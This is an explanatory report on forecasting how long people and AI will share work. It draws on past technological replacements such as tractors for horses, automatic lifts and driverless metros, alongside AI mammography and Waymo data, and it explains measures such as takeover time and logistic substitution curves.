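# How long mixed human and AI operation lasts: forecasting from past technological transitions, and the safety problems of the mixed phase

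## What mixed human and AI operation is, and when it starts and ends

A new technology rarely replaces an old one all at once. American farmers worked horses and tractors side by side for decades, and people and AI systems now share work in hospitals, offices and on roads. The mixed phase is the period in which both people and AI do a substantial part of a given kind of work, or run parts of the same system. Its length matters for jobs and safety, because some failures happen only while people and machines operate together. Forecasting that length from past transitions requires first defining what to time, which is hard partly because people and AI mix in two ways.

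### Teams and shared systems

In a human–AI team, a person and an AI work on the same task. Breast screening in Sweden is a well-studied example. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women there either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

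In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds fell from 1.76 per 1,000 women without AI to 1.55 with it. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12% cut, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but a person still looked at every mammogram.

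A shared system is a network in which people run some units and machines run others, as on California's roads. According to regulators' data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Most of the traffic around these cars has a human driver. Waymo's remote staff also helped the cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides, so the shared system contains a human–AI team in which people play a small part.

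The two kinds of mixing can end at different times. A team ends when the person no longer adds enough to the task to be worth the cost, which depends on skill and price. A shared system ends when the last human-run units leave it, which depends on how long those units last, who owns them and whether anyone forces them out. If Waymo's cars stopped needing remote help next year, they would still meet human drivers for as long as people kept ordinary cars. Equally, every car on a road could be driverless while remote staff still rescued the ones that got stuck.

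### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes the first kind of mixing by dividing the history of any field of work into three periods according to who does the work best.

| Period | Who performs best | Best split of $1,000 | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People, clearly; AI helps a little at most | All to people | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
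| Cyborg | People and AI together, ahead of either alone | Some to each | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | AI; people add nothing or do harm | All to AI | Chess, go, shogi |

Each field therefore has up to two transitions, one into the cyborg period and one out of it, and their timing varies by field. Kulveit and Hadshar thought that some fields might never reach the AI period, and that others might pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it. They also thought global supply chains had already been in the cyborg period for decades.

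The third column comes from a commenter beneath the post, who suggested looking at budgets. Suppose a manager has $1,000 for a project and wants the best result. In the human period, the manager spends it all on people. In the cyborg period, the manager splits it between people and AI, and would still spend some on both even if the price of either changed tenfold. The tenfold condition separates a mix based on different strengths from one based on a temporary price difference. A firm that keeps people only because they are slightly cheaper this year would drop them all if wages rose tenfold. In the AI period, the manager spends it all on AI, and moving even a dollar to people makes the result worse, either because it buys less capacity or because the human input adds noise.

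Adding a person can make a system worse for a given budget, because the person's time costs money. A common objection is that the person can always accept whatever the machine proposes, but that prevents any loss only if their time is free. Even then, as the commenter pointed out, a person whose advice is much worse than the machine's in 99.9% of cases improves the outcome only if somebody can tell which cases make up the other 0.1%.

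The commenter admitted that the test's boundaries are unclear. Artists already use weak AI somewhere in their business, so someone has to decide what counts as the core of the work before splitting the money. People who tell an AI system what they want also remain valuable to it even after it outperforms them at everything else, and the commenter was unsure which period that belongs to.

A larger difficulty for forecasting is that the best split of work between people and AI, which the test concerns, can differ from the actual split. Firms can keep paying people for years after the best human share has dropped to zero, or buy AI that is worse than their staff because it is cheap. So the mixed phase, when people and AI both do the work, need not begin or end at the same time as the cyborg period, when the two together would do it best.

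### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines three later points by how much a sector's output would fall if all the people working in it suddenly stopped.

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which the loss is less than 100%. Machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would cost more output than removing the people.
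- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

*H* is the share of output that would be lost without people, and *M* is the share that would be lost without machines. Adequacy is the moment *H* drops below 100%, parity is the moment *M* exceeds *H*, and supremacy is the moment *H* drops below zero.

*H* and *M* add up to 100% only when people and machines work separately. Suppose people in a depot sort 60 parcels an hour and robots at the next bench sort 40. Removing the people cuts output by 60%, and removing the robots cuts it by 40%. If they instead work in one line, where a robot lifts each parcel and a person reads the label, removing either stops the line, so both losses are 100% and the sum is 200%. The sum can also be below 100%. If either group could handle the day's parcels alone, removing just one of them would not reduce output, so both losses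 and their sum would be 0%.

Cotra uses farming to illustrate adequacy. Farming has been deeply mechanised for generations, and would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without machines. It still has not reached adequacy, because it would produce nothing without people to operate the tractors and combine harvesters. Similarly, a figure such as "AI writes 80% of the code" measures how much of the work AI does, but not how much would get done without people.

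Adequacy and parity normally fall within the cyborg period, and supremacy falls near the end of it. None of the three marks the start of the mixed phase, which can be well advanced while *H* is still 100%.

These milestones are also hard to date. In April 2026 Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and expected that AI agents left alone at an AI company would get stuck within weeks. But Cotra was not sure, and thought tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field slowly over some years. Nobody is likely to test this, because no company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it. Cotra's earlier definition of full automation is easier to picture. AI research is fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity.

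### What a forecaster has to fix first

Cotra warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Historians of energy have the same problem. Sovacool (2021) listed several possible meanings of "energy transition", including a change in fuel, in the machines that use it, or in the economic or regulatory system, and also raised the question of scale. In 2016, Sovacool had argued that some energy transitions were quick. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that these cases looked quick largely because Sovacool had measured something different. The rest of this report uses three terms from this kind of work.

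The stock is everything in use, and the flow is what people newly buy or build each year. The flow can change very quickly, while the stock takes decades to change. Electric cars made up 95.9% of new registrations in Norway in 2025 (Daily News, *Nearly all new cars sold in Norway are now electric*, 2026), yet about two in three passenger cars on the road still ran on fossil fuel (electrive, *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway*, 2026). Norwegian lorries are at an earlier stage of the same process. In the first eleven months of 2026, a quarter of new lorries were electric, but only 5.8% of all lorries were (Øvrebø, *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år*, 2026).

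*Takeover time* is the number of years a new technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of the total. The share usually follows an S-shaped substitution curve, and the most common formula for it is the logistic, share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the year in which the share reaches 50% and k sets the steepness. The takeover time is then about 4.4/k. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 9.2/k, a little over twice as long. Catalytic converters in American cars fit this pattern well. Grubler and colleagues report that every new car had one within a year, while the fleet took 10 years to reach 80% and 20 years to reach 98%.

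A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster bases an estimate on. These cases must resemble the new case, and they must all have been measured in the same way.

One choice is whether to consider a task or an occupation. Reading mammograms is a task, but radiologists also perform biopsies and talk to patients, so the reading could become fully automatic while the occupation remains.

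The choice of place matters as much. Darth Sahara's Russian trade-press article *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) cites estimates by the data firm YipitData that robotaxis took 15% of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. If the mixed phase starts at 10%, it has started in those cities, but the United States as a whole is still well below that share because most towns have no robotaxis. Grubler and colleagues found that small markets generally change faster than large ones, and that late adopters change faster than pioneers because they receive a technology that others have already debugged. A duration taken from one city or one fast-moving firm will therefore tend to be too short for a country.

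Cotra's milestones, including supremacy, concern what AI could do if people stepped aside. Takeover times from the history of technology are based on what people actually installed, so a forecaster who uses one to predict the date of supremacy confuses deployment with capability.

Whether AI operation appears to be growing or shrinking can even depend on the unit counted. Hubbard reports that Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its rides fell by 3%. The share of miles driven with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles. Neither miles nor rides are the correct measure for every purpose.

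Finally, the length of a transition depends on the market share at which it counts as complete. Sovacool used 25%, where older studies had used 50%, and Grubler and colleagues say this halved the durations. On a logistic curve, that is right if the transition is measured from a 10% share. If it is measured from 1%, the lower cut-off shortens the duration by only about a quarter, so it is useful to report both the starting and ending shares. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses the extreme endpoint of an AI population that could sustain itself without people. Cotra calls this a late milestone and suggests weaker ones that may be more useful for policy, such as how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need expertise or could just follow the AIs' directions.

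### One office, many durations

A hypothetical insurance office shows how much these choices can change the result. It receives 1,000 claims a week. A person would take 15 minutes to handle each of the 800 simple claims and four hours to handle each of the 200 disputed ones. Simple claims are therefore 80% of the claims but only 20% of the hours of work. The table shows the share that AI settles with no person involved.

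| Year | Simple claims | Disputed claims | All claims | All work, weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 72% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 12 | 100% | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| 16 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 97% |

If the mixed phase starts when AI's share reaches 10% and ends when it reaches 90%, the phase lasts two years for the single task of settling simple claims, from year 1 to year 3. For all claims, counted one by one, it lasts seven years, from year 1 to year 8. If the forecaster weights claims by the hours they would take a person, it starts in year 2 and lasts ten years, because disputed claims account for most of those hours.

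The length of the mixed phase also depends on the cut-off. Measured by number of claims, the office passes 25% within about a year of the start but doesn't reach 99% until year 16, so the mixed phase lasts about one year with a 25% cut-off and fifteen with a 99% cut-off.

Suppose also that in year 5 the managers test the AI on a batch of disputed claims and find that it does better and costs less without the adjusters than with them. If the mixed phase is defined by capability, it has ended after four years. The office still keeps its adjusters on most disputed claims, because customers have a right to ask for a person and the managers want to avoid a conflict with the regulator.

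The office was an early adopter. If the slowest insurer in the country starts eight years later and goes through the same stages at the same pace, it reaches 90% of its hours in year 20. A forecaster who measures the mixed phase from its start at the first office to its end at the last insurer gets 18 years.

The transition lasts longest when measured by employment. If the office hires its last adjuster in year 5, at the age of 30, that person could hold the job until about year 40. But if the AI had also drafted a letter for every claim from its first month, a forecaster who counted the claims that involved any AI would find 100% immediately and have no transition to measure.

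All these figures, from one year to nearly forty, are correct for the same office, and which one to use depends on what the forecast is for. A union negotiating over retraining needs the hiring date and the ages of the staff. A road authority worried about collisions between driverless cars and human drivers needs the share of miles that people still drive, since this largely determines how often the two meet. That share depends on which cars are on the road and how much people use the old ones, so sales figures alone will make the end of mixed operation look much closer than it is.

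## Choosing past transitions to compare with

After settling on a measure, a forecaster still has to choose which past transitions to apply it to. A forecaster who compares AI with steam power will expect people and machines to share work for most of a century, while one who compares it with colour television will expect about fifteen years.

The safest way to build a reference class is to write the rule for inclusion before looking up any durations. For driverless cars, the rule might be to include every case in which a new kind of vehicle began to replace an old kind on a network that both could use. The forecaster then collects all the cases that fit, including any that stalled, measures how long the new kind took to grow between the same two shares in each case, and reports the spread of durations as well as the middle value. The class is usually small, so it helps to check it against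 larger collections of transitions.

### Two large collections

The main collection of takeover times comes from Arnulf Grübler, one of the three researchers who replied to Sovacool in 2016. He worked with Nebojša Nakićenović and others at a research institute near Vienna, fitting S-shaped curves to historical records from the United States. *Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996) reports two samples. The group's own 117 cases have a mean takeover time of 57.5 years. Adding well-documented cases from other researchers brings the total to 265 and lowers the mean to 41 years.

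The standard deviation in each sample is about as large as the mean, because some changes took two or three centuries. The most common takeover times were between 15 and 30 years, so the mean overstates how long a typical case took. The samples also include non-technological changes, such as those in literacy, infant mortality and kinds of job. Some cases track how a technology grew rather than how it replaced an older one. American canals took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their greatest length, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64, but these figures don't measure how long older ways of travelling survived.

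The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of when a technology arrived are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of each country's curve. In simplified form, the curve is

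log of use = a + bt + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to a recent arrival. Changing D slides the curve sideways, and changing a moves it up or down, which captures how heavily the country uses the technology.

The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. In Comin and Hobijn's published version (2010), the average is 45. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, differences between countries explained 18%, and the overlap between the two explained another 11%. Technology therefore explained about three times as much of the variation as country did, which is a good reason to choose the technologies in a reference class carefully.

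An adoption lag mostly covers the years before the mixed phase, when a country has none of the new technology, so it doesn't measure how long the mixed phase lasts. The old way can also remain in use after the new technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, therefore makes separate estimates of when a technology arrived in each country and how intensively the country uses it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, applies the same approach to more recent data. It found that developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

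### Whether newer technologies spread faster

Adoption lags have become shorter. Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, with large differences by the age of the technology.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
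| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across the whole set, newer technologies arrived sooner, with the lag falling by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or by two thirds over a century. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration began long before computers. In an earlier paper with Emilie Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, they found that countries lagging in the use of a technology caught up with the leaders three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones.

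The newest figures probably exaggerate the trend. The 4G data run from 2012 to 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and places that 4G has yet to reach are missing from the average. The spindle data cover two centuries, long enough to include latecomers. The only technologies in the set from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, which Fink and colleagues measured by how many people live within coverage, not by how many use the service. Operators can often put new equipment on masts they already own, whereas solar power and electric cars needed more new equipment and were slow to spread.

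In slides on diffusion rates, Grübler calls the general acceleration "more myth than reality" and points out that the internet and mobile phones spread on top of existing infrastructure. According to the 1996 article, change also seems faster because more technologies are now spreading at once, so society as a whole can change faster even if no single replacement does. There is therefore good evidence that new technologies reach countries sooner than they used to, but much weaker evidence that they finish replacing old ones sooner. AI software also spreads over existing networks, so a short arrival lag is plausible, but this doesn't show how long the mixed phase will last.

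### Twelve replacements

The table lists twelve cases in which a new technology took over work from an old one. Grübler gives only the duration for five of them. The dates for the other seven are approximate and rest mostly on national statistics of farming, shipping, railways and telephones. The dates for lifts and metros have other sources and need some explanation.

| Replacement | First commercial use | 10% | 90% | Last use of the old way | Years from 10% to 90% | Measure |
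|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid for ordinary maize, Iowa | 1920s | 1936 | 1940 | Continues | 4 | Maize acreage |
| Cars for horses, US roads | 1890s | – | – | Mostly gone by the 1930s | 12 | Cars and non-farm draught animals |
| Cars with catalytic converters, US | 1970s | – | – | – | 12 | Cars in use |
| Diesel for steam locomotives, US | 1925 | 1945 | 1957 | About 1960 | 12 | Locomotives in service |
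| Colour for black-and-white television, US | 1950s | – | – | – | 15 | Television sets |
| Automatic lifts for lift operators, New York | 1950 | 1951 | 1974 (extrapolated) | A few remain | 23 | Operators employed |
| Machines for hand labour, Russian coal mines | – | – | – | – | 28 | Mechanised share |
| Tractors for horses, US farms | 1890s | 1920s | 1950s | A few remain | About 30 | Draught power |
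| Dial for operators, AT&T | 1890s | Mid-1920s | Mid-1950s | 1970s | About 30 | Telephones on dial |
| Steam for sail, British ships | 1812 | 1860 | 1910 | About 1950 | 50 | Registered tonnage |
| Coal for wood, US | – | – | – | Continues | 80 | Fuel use |
| Driverless for driver-run metros, world | 1981 | 2022 | Not reached | Continues | Unknown | Route length |

The lift figures come from a union president's count in a 1963 news report that the site Realtime1960s reproduces. New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of about 9% a year. At that rate, 90% of the 1950 jobs would have gone by 1974. The union president expected the operator to be "a thing of the past" within a decade, or by about 1973.

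The length of a transition also depends on the region measured. Iowa's maize farmers switched in four years, but the United States as a whole took well over a decade, so a table that used the national figure would have no four-year case.

### Driverless metros

Driverless metros are worth examining because they are a modern, unfinished case of machines replacing people who operate vehicles. The first line opened in Kobe in 1981, according to Railway Technology. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counts only lines that can run with no staff on the train. By that definition, the world had 205 km of driverless metro in 2000, 497 km in 2010, 1,277 km in 2020 and 2,279 km in 2023. Dividing by the total length of all metros gives a driverless share of 6% in 2013, just over 10% in 2022 and 11% in 2023. Driverless metros therefore took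 41 years to reach 10%, the share at which the takeover time starts.

The date when driverless metros reach a 10% share depends on what is counted. In 2023, 30% of cities with a metro had at least one driverless line, but only 9% of metro cars were driverless. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a separate study, in which UITP took part, that found 1,686 km of driverless lines in 2023. That was 9% of total metro length, so by that count the share had not yet reached 10%.

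Forecasts for driverless metros have been both too low and too high. An early one, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, came true two years early. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) then predicted that cities would add about 2,000 km in five years to the existing 1,026 km, but they added about 1,250 km. That forecast relied on confirmed projects, which suggests that forecasts can be too optimistic even when they count only approved construction.

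Almost all the growth in driverless metro has come from new lines. Nuremberg converted an existing line in 2009 and Paris converted Line 1 in 2012, but UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7% of the growth up to 2028, because it is hard to install the equipment while passengers are using the line. Unless conversion becomes easier, the end of the mixed phase is very distant. Drivers ran about 18,200 km of metro in 2023. If cities converted none of it and built only driverless lines from now on, the world's network would have to grow to about 182,000 km before drivers ran only 10% of it. That would take 160 years at the recent pace of about 1,000 km a year, or about 37 years if the network kept growing by 6% a year, its average since 2010. In fact, only about a third of the length that cities added between 2021 and 2023 was driverless.

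### Matching by mechanism

The median of the twelve cases is about 25 years, assuming the transition to driverless metros is slower than that, which seems safe. Half of the cases fall roughly between 12 and 40 years. Restricting the comparison to a narrower class of transitions changes the median a lot.

| Reference class | Cases | Median takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 12 | About 25 years |
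| Famous cases: tractors, dial telephones, steamships, coal | 4 | About 40 years |
| Changes to vehicles on existing roads or tracks: cars, catalytic converters, diesel locomotives | 3 | 12 years |
| Machines taking over a paid worker's task: lifts, coal mines, telephones, metros | 4 | About 29 years |

It is better to choose past transitions by asking what made each replacement fast or slow and whether the same causes apply to the shift from human to AI operation. Famous transitions come to mind first and give the longest estimates of the mixed phase, but their fame is a poor reason to expect this shift to resemble them.

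One such mechanism is a machine taking over a task that somebody was paid to do. The saving then depends on wages, and the people who lose work may resist. Tractors are not in this class because they mainly replaced horses and still needed a driver. Including them would only raise the median to about 30 years.

Another factor is compatibility with the existing network. A car could use a road full of horses, and a diesel locomotive could run on the same track as a steam engine, so owners could switch one unit at a time. Driverless metros mostly need their own lines. In his slides, Grübler scores past cases on infrastructure needs, dependence on other technologies, scale, and advantage over the old way. The spread of railways and the switch from wood to coal have the highest total scores among his examples and also took the longest.

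The life of the old equipment also affects how long a transition takes. Catalytic converters took 12 years to spread through the car fleet, as long as cars had taken to replace horses. Grübler suggests that this is because working horses and cars both lasted about 10 to 12 years. Airlines eliminated most flight engineer jobs by retiring aircraft that had been built with a third crew seat. But American railways scrapped many steam locomotives that had years of service left, because diesels were so much cheaper to run. Equipment life is therefore a better guide to the length of a transition when the new technology's advantage is modest.

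Driverless cars fit two of these classes. They are a change to vehicles on existing roads, which suggests about 12 years, and they take over a paid driver's task when they replace taxis, which suggests about 29. The metro is the only case in the table that combines driverless vehicles with a paid driver's job, and it has no end date yet. A forecaster could report both medians, or argue that one mechanism will determine how long the transition lasts. Averaging them to 20 years would hide the difference. Classes of three or four cases can suggest a middle value but are far too small to show how long an unusually slow transition might last.

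### Quick cases, failures and start dates

A reference class can also be biased by which cases people write about. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Its main examples are the steam engine and the electric motor. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries later, and the electric motor took about fifty years to transform factories. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) compares AI with steam, electricity and computing, and notes that steam did little for British productivity before 1830, though computing brought gains faster. These comparisons are reasonable for economic growth, but they measure how long a technology took to change a whole economy, which can be much longer than the mixed phase in any one kind of work.

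Quick replacements attract less attention because there is less to explain. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines why AT&T was so slow to automate telephone exchanges. It mentions hybrid maize, antibiotics and washing machines as changes that did not require a business to reorganise. Grübler acknowledged that the large samples also underrepresent quick changes. If the group had documented more short-lived changes, such as clothing fashions, the fastest changes would probably have been the most common. Adding other researchers' cases had already cut the mean duration by more than 16 years.

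Leaving out failures biases the reference class in a different way. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread across both rich and poor countries, so their lags describe only successes. Most inventions never spread. Grübler mentions more than a thousand American patents for devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from setting fire to their surroundings. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Some driverless transport systems also failed. Berlin closed its automated M-Bahn in 1991 after two years, and Birmingham's airport maglev ran only from 1984 to 1995, although Railway Technology reported that no city with an automated metro had gone back to a conventional one.

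Complete replacement of an occupation is rarer still. According to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*, the economist James Bessen examined what had happened to the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Some others disappeared because demand for them ended or their technology became obsolete. The lift row in the table is therefore an exceptional case, and a class of such cases can only be used to estimate how long replacement takes if it happens.

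A forecaster should estimate the chance of completion separately. Suppose the chance is 70% and completed replacements follow the spread in the table. The overall median is the time by which half of all outcomes, including those that never complete, have reached 90%. That happens when about 71% (0.5 / 0.7) of the replacements that eventually complete have done so, which takes around 30 years instead of 25. If the chance of completion is below 50%, there is no median date.

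Even when everyone agrees on which transitions to compare, the length of each depends on the start date chosen. The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates the first lift without an operator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. But Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, in Elevator World, traces such lifts to private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s. It also describes a switch on some 1920s lifts that let operators drive at rush hour and passengers use push buttons when the building was quiet. The transition took about 82 years to reach the 90% mark if it started in 1892, when Nichols says lift buttons appeared, but only 24 if it started in 1950.

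A late start date, by contrast, makes the lag look shorter. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype in 1973, which gives the 37-year lag. Electric cars were already on sale in American cities around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. Similarly, London's Post Office Railway carried mail on driverless trains from 1927, more than fifty years before Kobe opened its line. Measuring from 10% to 90% avoids most of these disputes but leaves out the slow early years. Forecasting when a mixed phase will begin therefore requires a separate estimate of those years.

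### When the old technology keeps growing

Some historians object to timing replacements at all. David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people use. The German army, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with hundreds of thousands of horses. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that new energy sources have mostly added to old ones and often increased demand for them. Coal did not simply replace wood, because mines needed huge quantities of timber to hold up their tunnels.

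The coal row in the table is open to this objection. Its 80 years cover the change in the split between coal and wood, which doesn't show whether people used less wood. A technology can lose share while its use grows, as happened with human-driven metros. Between 2013 and 2023, the driverless share of metro length rose from 6% to 11%, but the length of human-driven lines also grew by 77%, from about 10,300 km to 18,200 km, because cities were building so many metros of both kinds.

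Old technologies don't always survive in this way, though. Horses at first became more common as railways spread, and Roots of Progress quotes an American census report of 1860 on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Trains carried goods over long distances, but horses were still needed to take them to and from the station. Cars and lorries then took over those short trips too, and Grübler found that the millions of horses and mules on American roads practically disappeared in less than three decades. A new technology that does one part of a job well can increase demand for whatever does the rest, but one that does the whole job usually reduces the old one's use in absolute terms, as well as its share.

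A forecast about AI therefore needs separate estimates of the share of work people do and the amount they do. If the number of scans triples and AI reads most of them, radiologists could still read more scans than before. Saying that the mixed phase ends when the human share falls below 10% would not imply that few people will still be doing the work.

The date of last use is a poor substitute for either estimate. Thomas Edison began supplying direct current in New York in 1882, and the city's utility cut off its last direct-current customers in 2007. Measuring to the date of last use would make the transition 125 years long, even though alternating current became the standard long before 2007.

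## Measuring how long a replacement takes: horses and tractors

The takeover time of about 30 years given above for tractors comes from a calculation that works for any replacement with a few reliable counts. American farms are a good example because government statisticians counted both horses and tractors for decades. The farm data also show how a correctly measured takeover time can mislead. For about ten years before tractors supplied half of the pulling power on farms, they had already made up most of the new power that farmers acquired.

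### Fitting the curve

The standard method comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. The new technology's share, f, grows in proportion to both its own size and the share that the old technology still holds:

df/dt = b·f·(1 − f)

Growth is therefore slow at first, when few people use the new technology, and slow again at the end, when few are left to switch. Dividing by f(1 − f) and integrating gives

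ln(f / (1 − f)) = b(t − t₀)

which is the logistic formula given earlier, rearranged and with b in place of k. The quantity f / (1 − f) is the ratio of new to old. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can plot it against the year, draw the best line and read off b as the slope. The ratio is 1/9 when the share is 10% and 9 when the share is 90%. It grows 81-fold in between, so the takeover time is ln(81)/b, or about 4.39/b.

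Fisher and Pry tried this on 17 substitutions, including margarine for butter and detergent for soap. According to Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977), most fell close to a single line once they were put on a common time scale. Peterka's explanation is that, under some simplifying assumptions, market shares follow this curve when each technology has to pay for its own expansion out of its earnings and one is cheaper to produce than the other.

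*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimated the pulling power available on American farms from the numbers of animals and tractors and the average power of each.

| Year | Tractors' share of horsepower | Ratio of tractor to animal power | Logarithm of the ratio | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | 0.12 | −2.11 | 12% |
| 1930 | 40.0% | 0.67 | −0.41 | 34% |
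| 1940 | 64.8% | 1.84 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 7.13 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 28.4 | 3.35 | 97% |

The years are evenly spaced around 1940, so the best-fitting line is easy to find by hand. Multiplying each logarithm by its distance in years from 1940 (−20, −10, 0, 10, 20) and adding the results gives 132.9. Dividing that by the sum of the squared distances, 1,000, gives a slope b of 0.133, which means the ratio of tractor to animal power grew by about 14% a year. The line's height in 1940 is the average of the five logarithms, 0.68. The line therefore crossed zero about five years earlier (0.68/0.133), which puts the midpoint at 1935. The takeover time is 4.39/0.133, or 33 years, from about 1918 to 1951.

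The curve is within two percentage points of the estimates in every year except 1930, when the estimate for tractors was almost six points above it. Regions differed more in when they switched than in how long they took. The same calculation puts the midpoint at about 1931 in the Pacific states, with a takeover time of 37 years. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the midpoint came about 12 years later and the takeover time was 31 years. This agrees with the earlier finding that late adopters change faster, but with only five data points per region, the six-year difference is weak evidence.

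### Counting farms or animals instead

The replacement looks much slower when measured by the share of farms that owned a tractor. That share was 3.6% in 1920, 23.1% in 1940 and 46.9% in 1950. It passed 10% in about 1927 and was still 80.8% in 1969, so by this measure the takeover time was more than 42 years.

One reason for the difference is that large farms, which needed the most power, bought tractors first. In 1940, more than three quarters of farms that produced between $6,000 and $9,999 of output a year had a tractor. Ownership figures also understate use, because farmers could hire a neighbour's tractor. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that at least 40% of tractors did some work for hire. Tractor owners with small farms were especially likely to hire theirs out, since the income helped them pay for the machine.

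The horsepower figures have the opposite weakness. They measure capacity, so an idle tractor counts in full, and they make animals look scarcer than they were because farmers were adding so much power. Total horsepower on farms almost quadrupled between 1920 and 1960. In 1940, tractors accounted for 65% of the total, but farms still had 65% of their 1920 animal power, and even in 1960 they had 14% of it. Someone forecasting demand for oats would have needed the number of animals. In 1930, with tractors at 40% of horsepower, American farmers still used 65 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, down from a peak of 93 million in 1915.

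### What breeders did

All these measures describe the stock of power on farms. Olmstead and Rhode, who treat the tractor's spread as a problem of replacing capital, argue that the flow shows a much earlier change. Horses are durable assets that take about three years to raise for work, so breeders have to judge what the animals will be worth some years ahead.

Tobin's q is the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of producing a new one. Olmstead and Rhode calculated it for horses. When the price of a grown horse falls below the cost of raising a colt, breeding loses money. The ratio and the breeding rate both dropped sharply in the early 1920s. From 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7% to 9%, spread over roughly three years.

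Breeders were leaving the business as well as cutting back. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs peaked in about 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. The Department of Agriculture published an article headed "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight", and by 1931 it was reporting that breeders produced only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd.

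The herd could shrink only as fast as its animals died, so the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. The average age of tractors also rose, from about 3 years to 8.5, because the machines bought in the first rush were getting older. A rising average age is therefore a sign of decline only if few new units are coming in.

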